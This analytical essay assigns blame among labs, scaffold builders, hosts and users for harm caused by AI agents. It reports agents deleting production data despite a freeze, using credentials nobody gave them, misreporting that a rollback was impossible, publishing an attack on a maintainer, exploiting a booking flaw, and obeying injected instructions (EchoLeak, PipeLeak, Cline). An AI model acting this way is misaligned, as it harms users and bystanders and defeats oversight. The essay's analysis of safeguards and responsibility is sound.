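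Anthropic could foresee the failure more precisely than anyone else, though it knew nothing of PocketOS's files or Railway's API rules. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, which reports the company's safety tests, warned that the model was at times "overly agentic" and took risky actions without first seeking permission. In one test, according to The American Bazaar, the model used a GitHub token that was not its own, and in another it used a Slack token that it found in its environment. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes a further warning about "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" during internal use. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw*, Anthropic released the model on 5 February, so the lab had known for about eleven weeks before the incident that the model sometimes took and used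 credentials nobody had given it.

Anthropic can fairly say that it published a warning specific enough to suggest a precaution. Cursor, whose business depends on knowing how models behave, should have read the warning and acted on it. It is much less reasonable to expect Cursor's customers to find it in a document of more than 200 pages. Publishing the warning therefore moves some of the blame from the lab to the scaffold builder, but very little to the user.

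It is harder to judge whether Anthropic could have prevented the behaviour. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a summary of Anthropic's test results, puts the rate of destructive actions in production at 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer model is dated 7 April, seventeen days before the deletion. A large improvement was therefore possible, but the figures do not show what it required or whether Anthropic could have made it in Opus 4.6 by February. Even at the lower rate, a widely used model will sometimes destroy something, so hosts and scaffold builders need their own barriers.

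Railway probably deserves the largest share of the blame for the deletion itself, because it could have made the command reversible for every customer with little effort. PocketOS deserves a large share of the blame for the disruption that followed. Anthropic deserves less blame for this one loss, since others could have stopped the deletion more reliably. But its duty to correct the model is at least as strong as the others' duties, because the tendency that led to this deletion can do harm wherever the model runs.

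### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, lost a production database to Replit's coding agent. Replit also hosts the applications that customers build with the agent. Lemkin wrote on X that he had declared a freeze on all changes. The agent still deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then told him that a rollback could not restore the data, but he tried one and it worked. An agent's account can be wrong even about facts the user can check, which is another reason to be cautious about the PocketOS confession.

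At PocketOS, Cursor could say that Railway should have delayed the deletion, while Railway could say that Cursor should have asked first. Replit could not shift blame this way, because it had built the software that carried out the agent's commands and also ran the database that accepted them. It therefore controlled confirmation, the separation of test data from live data, and recovery. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones and add a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

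Lemkin could also argue more convincingly than Crane that he had done his part. He had not left a powerful token in a stray file, and he had told the agent to change nothing. One could still criticise him for keeping valuable records within reach of an agent he was trying out, but Replit had sold him a service that put the agent and the records together. The lab that trained the underlying model bears some responsibility for the model's failure to follow the freeze. Most of the rest belongs to Replit, because it could have enforced the freeze in software instead of relying on the model to obey.

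### The law professor's files

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages of some old lecture notes while he was at lunch. By the time he returned, it had deleted his syllabus for the term and a year of notes on constitutional law. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, dates the incident to 4 November 2026. According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*, the agent admitted to deleting the files through its "own carelessness". Baude recovered them from Dropbox, which keeps earlier versions of files.

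The agent's apology is no more useful here than it was at PocketOS. Cross notes that nobody has disclosed which model Baude used or how it reached his files, and that the cause could have been a misread instruction, a fault in the file tools or permissions that were too broad. A misread instruction is mainly a failure of the model, while a fault in the tools is the responsibility of whoever built the scaffold. If Baude used one of Anthropic's own apps, Anthropic built both the model and the scaffold, so the distinction matters much less to him.

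Baude deserves very little of the blame under any of these explanations. A software company should know that credentials and backups need care, but a reasonable professor has much less cause to expect that an agent asked to renumber pages might delete his syllabus. He could have copied the notes into a separate folder and given the agent only that, which would have taken a few minutes and is a small effort for someone who knows the risk. As reports of such losses spread, users will find it harder to say that they did not know. For now, the maker of the app knows far more about the risk than its users do, and it could make the agent move files to a recoverable bin instead of erasing them.

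Dropbox kept old versions of Baude's files where the agent could not erase them, so he was protected without having to foresee the deletion. He lost some time and had a fright, but he might otherwise have lost a year's work. Railway's API failed to give PocketOS the same protection.

Even a user who takes the obvious precaution may lose data. Cross also describes an unverified account from September 2026 of a developer who told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to change only a test copy of a project, not the original. The agent reportedly deleted about 48,000 of the original files in 103 seconds. The reported cause was a Windows directory junction, a link that makes a folder in one place appear to be somewhere else, so the original files seemed to be part of the copy. If the account is accurate, the developer did what a user could reasonably be expected to do. The scaffold could have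 checked where each link led before allowing a deletion, so most of the blame would fall on Anthropic as the scaffold's builder.

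## Who is to blame when an agent was given too much freedom?

Who is to blame for the PocketOS deletion depends partly on whether the user had switched off the agent's requests for approval. Such autonomy settings control which actions an agent may take without asking a person, and coding agents offer the widest range of them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the options in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. The table groups the main options and adds the automated review that Anthropic introduced in March 2026.

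| Setting | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before each action | The agent pauses before every file change or command | Users may stop reading the prompts |
| List of allowed actions | Actions that match a rule run at once, and the rest need approval | One broad rule can cover almost anything |
| Session-wide approval | One approval at the start covers the whole session | The user agrees before knowing what the agent will do |
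| Sandbox | The agent acts freely inside a closed-off space | The space has to be set up correctly |
| Automated review | A second program checks each action and blocks risky ones | It misses some of them |
| No approval, or "YOLO mode" | Everything runs | Nobody checks an action before it happens |

The scaffold builder chooses which setting a new user starts with. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked for permission before every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called this a safe default but conceded that it prevented users from starting a large task and walking away. Some developers avoided the prompts with an option called "dangerously-skip-permissions".

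On 14 August, automated review ("auto mode") became the default in Claude Code on Anthropic's individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that a classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and risky, checks each step. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Users can switch modes with a keystroke, and an organisation's administrators can set another default for their staff or disable auto mode. The announcement recommends that people review the agent's high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, but a user who accepts the default may never see that advice.

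### How carefully people approve

Anthropic changed the default partly because users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts were probably for harmless commands, as the company says, so the figure alone does not prove that users were careless. They also rejected 39% of the plans Claude asked them to approve, which suggests they do think when they can judge what they are agreeing to. A typical permission prompt, by contrast, shows only a raw command on one line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a Python setup script, which looks routine although the script could contain anything.

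In another experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a practice environment and, partway through each session, replaced one ordinary prompt with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had no files of their own to lose, so they may have paid less attention than they would at work, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its product does better than human review. Still, the decline over a session fits older research, summarised in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), which found that people pay less attention to a computer warning the more often they see it.

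Many users avoid permission prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. In a 16-person study for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 participants used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only 3 read them carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80, the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31 the user had approved a prompt that did not make the command's effects clear. Because the sample contains only sessions that went wrong, it cannot show how risky it is to switch off approval.

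Switching off manual approval is not always careless. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users enable automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to supervise the agent by interrupting it rather than by approving each action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver work rather than growing trust. A logged click on "approve" is therefore weak evidence that the user understood and accepted the risk.

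### The Kiro outage at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro disrupted part of the company's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported the disruption in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, and The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes that report. Engineers had let Kiro change a system that customers used, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". According to the newspaper, AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers who operated them and gave the tools the same permissions. The engineers also made the changes without a second person's approval, which AWS normally required.

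Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and not AI. The interruption affected one service, Cost Explorer, in one region. Customers use Cost Explorer to track their cloud spending, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about the interruption. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer had been using a role, a set of permissions attached to an account, that was broader than expected. The spokesperson called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue" and added that Kiro by default requests authorisation before taking any action.

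These accounts are closer than their tone suggests, since in both the agent had more access than it should have had. They differ mainly on whether to call that access or the agent's freedom the cause.

Amazon's best argument is that the same role would have let a person delete the environment by hand. That is true, but it explains only why the agent could delete a live system, not why it chose to. An experienced engineer would probably have hesitated. Access and autonomy are also harder to separate than the spokesperson implied. Anthropic says one of its staff asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, which the classifier blocked. An unsupervised agent can therefore create an access problem as well as exploit one.

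If Kiro requests approval by default, then either the engineer approved the deletion or someone had configured Kiro not to ask. Amazon's statements do not specify which. An engineer who read the request and approved it made an ordinary mistake. If AWS let its engineers run the agent on live systems without approval, the company's decision was more important than the engineer's.

A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". The employee was referring to two incidents, but Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false. The remark is anonymous, and events look more predictable once they have happened. Still, the danger of letting an agent delete a live system with nobody else checking is easy to foresee. If the employee was right, that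 counts against AWS more than against the engineer, because AWS decided how much access its staff had and when someone else had to check their work.

Afterwards AWS introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for production access. The Decoder thinks these measures sit uneasily with the claim of user error. That doesn't quite follow, since a second reviewer is a normal remedy for human mistakes too. The measures are better evidence of who could have prevented the outage. A single engineer could not impose a review rule on AWS, while AWS could, and did so after the incident. (The Stack points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by an agent.)

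Amazon's account could therefore be accurate in every detail and most of the blame could still lie with the company, which built the agent, put it to work and employed the engineer. Blaming only "user error" risks making the engineer what researchers call a moral crumple zone, a person who absorbs the blame for a system they only partly controlled. It also protects the reputation of a product Amazon sells.

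Amazon came closer to a full explanation after outages on its retail website in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that an internal document had originally named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that the reference disappeared before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon said only one of them involved AI. It attributed the cause to its systems, which had let a team's user error have a broader impact than it should have.

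### Three agents that exceeded their task

Tighter access might have prevented the Kiro outage, but it helps less when an agent goes beyond what the user wanted while staying within its permissions. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described such cases. The study adds that agents are designed to look for another route after a user refuses a request, so a refusal may stop one action but not the agent's pursuit of the same goal.

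An AI agent committed Sebastian Heyneman to a Davos sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The agent ran on Tasklet, a product of the San Francisco startup Shortwave. Heyneman had authorised only a speaking slot or some meetings, but Shortwave's software let the agent message strangers and negotiate with them overnight. The model accepted the price against his original instructions, according to The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of the New York Times report. Heyneman could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually spent nearly €4,000 just to attend.

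Shortwave's founder, Andrew Lee, described the missing precaution himself when he said a user might let a bot draft any number of emails but prevent it from sending one without checking with them first. The newspaper does not report whether Tasklet had such a setting or whether Heyneman had turned it off. If the setting did not exist, Shortwave deserves most of the blame, because the danger was obvious and the check would have taken Heyneman a minute in the morning. If he had turned it off, he gave up the check for his own convenience, and it is reasonable for him to bear much of the cost.

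Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to its code, and he rejected it. The project requires a human to take part in new contributions and had set this task aside for beginners. The agent then published a 1,100-word blog post attacking him.

Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reproduces an anonymous statement that the agent's operator later made. The operator had authorised the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog often about its work. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The agent ran on OpenClaw, a free scaffold that let it publish without review and rewrite the file that defined its personality. The instructions in that file were to have strong opinions and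 not to stand down, but also not to be an asshole. By the operator's account, the model chose the target and wrote the accusations, and the operator did not read the post before it appeared.

The operator is unidentified and has an obvious reason to play down their part. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an agent. Even in the first case, the operator deserves most of the blame. They told the agent to stop asking, though no one had worn them down with prompts. Anyone who sets an agent to argue with strangers and blog about it can expect that it may insult one of them. Reading the post would have taken a few minutes. The operator also left the agent running for six days after the attack.

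OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, has a smaller share of the blame. Shambaugh notes that the default personality file already encouraged agents to have opinions and to be resourceful before asking. That same month, Steinberger told Bloomberg News that the tool and its security were "simply not done yet", according to The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026). Any lab's share is impossible to settle because the operator switched between models from several companies, so no single lab could see everything the agent was doing.

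**The gym waiting list.** The Australian booking case, which became public in August 2026, also involved OpenClaw. A man whom reporters call Andrew asked his agent to book him into gym classes. It found a flaw that let it reserve places far beyond the system's normal limit, and told him. He was fourth on the waiting list for another class, and *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) reports that he asked if the agent could move him up. To test whether it could cancel other people's reservations, the agent removed the person at the top of the list. The cancellation worked, and the agent could not reverse it when Andrew asked.

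Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) calls the original request innocuous. That is a fair description of Andrew's first message, which authorised ordinary bookings. In his second message he only asked a question, but jumping a queue always pushes other people back, and by then he knew the agent had already got around the system's limits. He deserves some blame for what followed, though he had little reason to expect an experiment on a real customer.

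The scaffold allowed the agent to send the booking system any request the system would accept. Steinberger told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that any scaffold could have done the same and the latest models from leading labs usually reject such behaviour. The first point is a weak defence, because a builder can require confirmation before an action that affects someone else, even if other builders don't. The second directs attention to the lab. Willison (2026) identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.6, the model also used at PocketOS, although Steinberger said Andrew's exact model was unspecified.

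The booking company could have taken the most obvious precaution. Its software did not check whether the person cancelling a reservation was the person who held it, a check that would also have stopped a dishonest human customer. In a statement, Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency (ASD, 2026) urged individuals to restrict agents to low-risk tasks and to approve actions that involve other people. It also warned online services that agents may find and exploit such flaws at speed. Specialists had anticipated this general kind of harm. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) notes in *AI Genie in the Wild* that he had used this sort of example as a hypothetical in his talks.

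The story rests largely on what Andrew told ABC News. He works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses, and Information Age reports considerable public doubt about his account.

### Does switching off a safeguard move the blame to the user?

A user who knowingly turns off approval gives up a protection to save time. The builder provided that protection and, in Claude Code's case, used an alarming name for the option that removes it. The user also knows better than the builder whether the agent is working on a practice file or a company's only copy of its records. If builders took all the blame regardless of what users chose, they might withdraw the option from everyone, including people who use it safely inside a sandbox.

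However, a builder can predict that many people will switch off permission checks. Anthropic knows that a quarter of sessions start without them, so it should expect more such sessions. Like the barge owner in Judge Hand's case about a busy harbour, it has to allow for people who are tired and behind schedule.

In the earlier example of a file-managing agent with an expected loss of $200, the builder's confirmation step meant the user didn't need to spend $50 to narrow the agent's credential. If that step removes only 13.6% of the loss instead of 80%, matching the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught, $172.80 of the loss remains. Narrowing the credential removes 90% of that and saves about $156, far more than it costs. A user who knows they no longer read the prompts should therefore limit what the agent can reach. But if the builder replaces the prompts with a check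 that removes 89% of the loss, only $22 remains, and the user no longer needs to spend the $50. These percentages are only illustrative, because some missed commands do far more damage than others. An ineffective safeguard leaves users with more to do, and the builder can relieve all of them of that work at once.

Yao would let a switch to autonomous mode count against an informed user, but only if the waiver is also specific and in proportion to the risk. Someone who disables approval for an afternoon inside a sandbox meets that standard, but someone who clicks "Always Allow" to get rid of a prompt they don't understand does not. MJ Rathbun's operator plainly knew that the agent would reply without asking, but a general instruction to reply is not specific permission to attack a named person. Yao would not let that instruction excuse the design without detailed warnings, a limited permission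 or a fresh check before publication. Yao also thinks a single prompt at setup does little once an agent has been acting on its own for days.

When auto mode is the default, a user who leaves the settings unchanged has not waived anything. The classifier let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, and Anthropic accepted that risk on the user's behalf. The risk may well be smaller than when users approved commands by reflex, which is a good reason for the change. But Anthropic can no longer respond to every failure by saying that the user approved the command.

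A waiver also covers only the person who gives it. Heyneman could accept the risk of an expensive mistake for himself, but MJ Rathbun's operator could not accept a risk to Shambaugh's reputation, and Andrew could not give up another customer's place in the queue. An informed override may weaken the user's complaint against the builder, but the builder cannot use it as a defense against a complaint from a stranger who never agreed to the risk.

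## Who is to blame when hidden instructions hijack an agent?

Unlike the cases at PocketOS, at Amazon and in Davos, a prompt injection involves an outsider who is trying to cause harm. The attacker puts text where an agent will read it, and the agent follows that text as though the user had written it. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) calls the attack indirect when the instructions are in content the agent retrieves, such as a document, a support ticket or a web page.

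Few people would dispute that the attacker is the main wrongdoer. But attackers are often anonymous, and a victim will also want to know why a stranger could command the agent by email at all.

### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

Well-written conventional software keeps commands and data apart. When a bank's program looks up a customer's name, it puts the name in a slot whose contents the database never runs as a command, whatever the customer typed. A language model has no such slot. The scaffold joins the system prompt, the user's request and the retrieved email into one long text, and the model bases its reply on all of it. Labels can mark where each part came from, and labs train their models to give the user's words priority. This training makes a model less likely to follow instructions in the email, but the model still might.

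Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim Security, compared such an agent to a person who does everything he reads. He saw two possible remedies: models that better distinguish instructions from data, or mandatory guardrails in the applications around them (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). In June 2026, Ariel Fogel, a researcher with the software security organisation OWASP, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

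A hijacked agent can leak data only if three conditions hold together. Willison (2025) calls them the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text an attacker can write, and a way to send data out. An assistant that only summarises public web pages reads plenty of hostile text but has no secrets to give away. One that searches a company's files and reads nothing from outside gives the attacker no way in. If the agent cannot send anything out, the attacker can make it mislead its user but cannot collect the data. (An attacker who wants to destroy data rather than steal it needs only an agent that reads the hostile text and has the power to delete.)

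The lab supplies none of these conditions. It trains a model that attackers can sometimes fool, but the scaffold builder decides which permissions the model has when it reads untrusted text. The deployer and the user can then expand or restrict those permissions.

Recent models resist most attacks. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's tests put the model's robustness at 99.99% against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones. If that means 2.87% of indirect attacks succeed, an attacker who sent 24 messages would have about an even chance of getting at least one through, assuming each attempt was independent and as hard as those in OpenAI's tests.

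Agents in commercial use may do much worse. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) describes a review of 100 of them in which only 11% withstood a single hostile document. The percentages are not directly comparable, because the review tested finished products and OpenAI tested a model. Still, neither result gives a builder reason to assume that the model will catch every attack.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

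Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant inside Outlook, Word, Teams and other office programs. In January 2025 Aim Security found that an outsider could make it leak a company's internal data by sending an employee one email. The employee did not have to click anything. Copilot came across the email, followed the instructions hidden in it, collected information from elsewhere in the company and put it into a request the attacker could observe. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak.

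Microsoft built the scaffold and ran the services that held the email and files, while the underlying models came mainly from OpenAI. Employers who bought Copilot were the deployers. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* traces the exposure to settings Microsoft had chosen, so employers could be at risk without making any mistake.

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft the same month. Microsoft tried a fix in April, found further problems in May and had closed the flaw by the time Aim published its findings in June. It treated the report as in scope and assigned the flaw a CVE number, which identifies it in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) records no exploitation. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated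 the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Customers had nothing to install because Microsoft made the repair on its own servers.

No customer lost data, so nobody owes compensation. If a criminal had found the same flaw, Microsoft would have had a partial excuse in January because, according to Gruss, it had tried and failed to block such attacks at several points. But the general danger was already known. Willison wrote that researchers had seen this kind of leak in a dozen products.

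By March the excuse would have been weaker, because Microsoft then knew of the exact flaw. Gruss called five months very slow, though he also said the problem was new and Microsoft needed time to brief the right teams. His company sells protection against such attacks, so he has some interest in making them sound alarming. While it worked on a full repair, Microsoft could perhaps have stopped Copilot from reading mail from outside the user's company. That would have annoyed paying customers, but it has to be weighed against the possible loss of any document Copilot could reach. An employee who had only received an email would deserve no blame in either month.

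### PipeLeak in Salesforce Agentforce

Businesses use Agentforce, a Salesforce product, to build agents that work on their sales records. Usually, an outside lab such as OpenAI or Anthropic trains the model, Salesforce provides the scaffold, and the business deploys the agent.

Many of these businesses have a web form where potential customers leave their details. In April 2026 Capsule Security disclosed that an attacker could write instructions into such a form. When an employee later asked the agent to look at the enquiry, the agent could treat those instructions as part of its task and email out the records of other potential customers. Anyone could fill in the form without logging in, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026). Capsule, which called the flaw PipeLeak, found no limit on how much data the agent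 would send.

Claw Times reports that Salesforce "remediated the specific scenario described" and made human confirmation the default before an agent acts by email. So Salesforce eventually treated the flaw as its own to fix, though it did not assign a CVE number.

That same week Capsule disclosed a similar flaw, ShareLeak, in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, and Microsoft did assign this one a vulnerability number. Capsule reported the flaw in November 2025 and Microsoft patched it in January 2026, but Claw Times reports that the patch did not fully stop the leak. According to a news report reposted on longform.social, the data would still leak even if Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the agent's behaviour as suspicious.

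A CVE number helps to assign blame, though it doesn't protect anyone by itself. Even when the vendor repairs the service centrally, deployers can learn from the number that the danger exists, and it sets a date after which the vendor cannot deny knowing about it. A business that never hears of a flaw can hardly be at fault for failing to work around it.

Salesforce had good reason to expect PipeLeak. In July 2025 another firm, Noma Security, had told it about ForcedLeak, a flaw with a severity score of 9.4 (The Hacker News, 2025) that also let an attacker plant instructions through a web form. The following month, Salesforce announced in its *Security Advisories* that agents would need human confirmation for eight kinds of action because of the risk of prompt injection. The list included cancelling an order and resetting a password, but not sending an email.

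Salesforce therefore knew that strangers could reach its agents through web forms, and it had already built the right kind of precaution. Extending it to email sooner would probably have been easy, as extending the deletion delay would have been for Railway before the PocketOS incident. If a criminal had used PipeLeak, Salesforce would have deserved the largest share of the blame after the criminal. The deploying business could have restricted the agent's email itself, but it would have needed to understand a risk that Salesforce understood far better. The lab would have deserved some blame because its model readily followed the planted text, but it could not see the form or know that the agent could send email.

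### When a vendor calls the flaw out of scope

Companies that receive security reports have rules about which problems count. Prompt injection fits these rules poorly because the software may be working as designed.

On 24 December 2025 the security firm PromptArmor (2026) reported a data leak in Notion AI, an assistant in the note-taking service Notion, through HackerOne, a company that handles such reports for software makers. Five days later the report was closed as "non-applicable". PromptArmor published its findings on 7 January. Notion got in touch the same day and was putting a fix in place by 8 January. Notion's engineers may never have seen the original report, but Notion chose who sorted its reports. The speed of the repair suggests that this sorting delayed the fix, rather than the difficulty or cost of the work.

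Anthropic took a more considered position on a flaw that the researcher Aonan Guan disclosed in April 2026. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* explains that he showed how comments on the code-sharing site GitHub could hijack agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub, including Claude Code Security Review, Anthropic's tool for checking proposed code changes. Anthropic replied that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", according to a copy of Guan's post on ThreatCluster. The company still rated the flaw 9.4, blocked one command, added a warning to the documentation and paid Guan $100. VibecodedThis' *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments* adds that all three companies paid rewards but none assigned a CVE number or published an advisory.

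Anthropic's statement usefully warns programmers who are deciding where to run the tool. It is weaker as a defence, because a tool that reviews proposed code will often read text from people the project has no reason to trust. Anthropic can point out that GitHub, by default, withholds a project's secret keys when an outsider proposes a change from their own copy of the project. A deployer who read the warning and still loosened that default would deserve much of the blame, but a line in the documentation reaches fewer people than a public advisory.

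Cline, an AI coding tool, is an example of what can happen when a developer doesn't answer a security warning. Its makers used Claude to sort problem reports on GitHub, which anyone could file. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says the agent that read them had permission to run commands and change files. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that a malicious report could hijack it. According to the timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Cline's makers ignored his emails, the last of which he sent on 7 February 2026. He published his findings two days later, and they fixed the flaw about 30 minutes after that.

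The repair came too late to prevent an attack. On 17 February, someone used a publishing credential that was still valid to release an altered version of Cline. It installed the OpenClaw agent on the computers of people who updated during the next eight hours. Cline said OpenClaw was not malicious, according to AI Incident Database's *Cline CLI*, but Cline's users had not asked for it.

The timeline weakens the case for blaming Khan for alerting criminals to the flaw, because an account it attributes to the attacker opened test reports on 31 January, nine days before he published. Cline is much more clearly at fault. It gave broad powers to an agent that read text from strangers, it had a specific warning, and the repair took half an hour. Snyk's *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes the attack as a combination of well-understood weaknesses, so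 Cline cannot easily claim that nobody could have foreseen it. Anthropic trained the model and made the component that Cline used to run it, but it did not choose to let every GitHub user give that component tasks.

### Does the attacker's crime excuse everyone else?

A company in Cline's or Salesforce's position may argue that a criminal caused the loss, rather than its own carelessness. American lawyers call a later event a superseding cause if it ends an earlier party's liability. The event must be so far outside the risks created by that party's carelessness that holding the party liable would be unfair.

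Courts once tended to excuse a negligent party when someone else's deliberate crime led to the harm. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad Co.* (1910), a derailed tank car spilled petrol into a street, a man struck a match, and the explosion injured a bystander. Kentucky's highest court held that the railroad could be liable if the man had lit the match innocently or carelessly, but not if he had meant to start a fire, because the railroad had no duty to expect a crime.

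Modern courts focus more on what made the defendant careless. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the predecessor of the summary Lior relies on, a third party's act does not end the defendant's liability, even when it is criminal, if the likelihood of that act is one of the hazards that make the defendant negligent. For example, a landlord who has a duty to repair a broken lock and neglects it cannot escape liability by blaming the burglar, because the lock was meant to keep burglars out.

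An agent builder who leaves out a check on outgoing messages is in much the same position. The check is useful largely because attackers try to hijack agents, so leaving it out is careless because of that very risk. Builders can no longer call the risk remote. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing tools to hijack agents.

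The defence could still work in unusual cases. If a builder carelessly left out the check, and a thief then bribed an employee to copy the same files, the crime would have little to do with the missing check. If an entirely new method of injection would have defeated every reasonable precaution, the builder was not careless in failing to stop it and does not need the defence.

A builder might also argue that the agent broke the chain of causation by choosing to obey the attacker. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts instead examine the system's "safety architecture" as evidence of whether the people behind it took enough care. For a hijacked agent, that means asking which actions the builder allowed text from strangers to trigger, and what checks were in place.

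### An email assistant forwards a client's file

Suppose an accountant uses an AI assistant that can read her firm's mailbox and send messages. She asks it to sort the morning's mail. One email contains hidden instructions, and the assistant forwards a client's tax file to the sender.

Researchers have demonstrated attacks very similar to this one. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes an email assistant that sent a user's private messages to an attacker's online form. The assistant's makers quickly fixed the flaw. In April 2026, PromptArmor told OpenAI that its Codex agent could leak legal and financial emails when a user had only asked it to sort an inbox. OpenAI has since fixed that flaw.

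In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks probing agents that had their own email accounts. Some agents disclosed sensitive information or obeyed people who were not their owners, while others resisted manipulation. The study placed no restrictions on the agents' tools, so a carefully designed commercial product should do better.

The accountant used the product as intended and deserves little blame. The client had no control over what happened. The firm owes the client confidentiality and must answer to them first, much as PocketOS had to answer to the rental companies. The lab should keep reducing the rate at which its model obeys hidden instructions and publish that rate honestly. After the attacker, most of the blame belongs to the builder, who let the assistant read strangers' emails, open client files and send attachments without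 a check.

Some invented costs show why. If each customer receives one malicious message a year, the model follows the instructions in 2.87% of them, and each leak costs $1,000, the expected loss is $28.70 per customer per year. The builder could require approval whenever the assistant tries to send a file to an address the user has never written to. These approval requests would be rare, so people would be more likely to read them than coding agents' constant prompts. If the check stopped nearly every leak, it would be worth adding at any cost up to almost $28.70 per customer per year. A leak of tax files could easily cost the people they describe more than $1,000.

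The verdict could also depend on whether the builder had been warned and whether the accountant had connected an extra tool that nobody had reviewed. The table gives the likely order of blame after the attacker.

| | Builder had no specific warning | Builder had a warning and ignored it |
|---|---|---|
| No extra tool | Builder, then lab | Builder, by a wide margin |
| The tool gave the assistant its only way to send files out | Accountant or her firm, then builder | Builder, then accountant or her firm |
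| The tool played no part in the leak | Builder, then lab | Builder, by a wide margin |

A warning changes what the builder knew and how easily it could have acted. How much blame it adds depends on how long the builder had before the attack. If the attack came the day after the report, the builder may have had no chance to respond. After five months, it would need a reason as good as Microsoft's, which is harder to give now that the problem is familiar. A builder that closed the report as "non-applicable" is more to blame than one still working on a repair, because it decided to leave its customers exposed.

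The extra tool matters only if it contributed to the leak. If the assistant could already send files anywhere, connecting a carelessly made calendar plug-in was unwise but made no difference. If the builder had deliberately left out the ability to send files, and the accountant added it with a plug-in from an unknown maker, then she completed the trifecta. The blame is then hers or her firm's, depending on whether the firm had told staff not to add tools. A builder that invites users to connect any tool still shares the blame, and bears more of it if someone had already warned it that emails can hijack the assistant.

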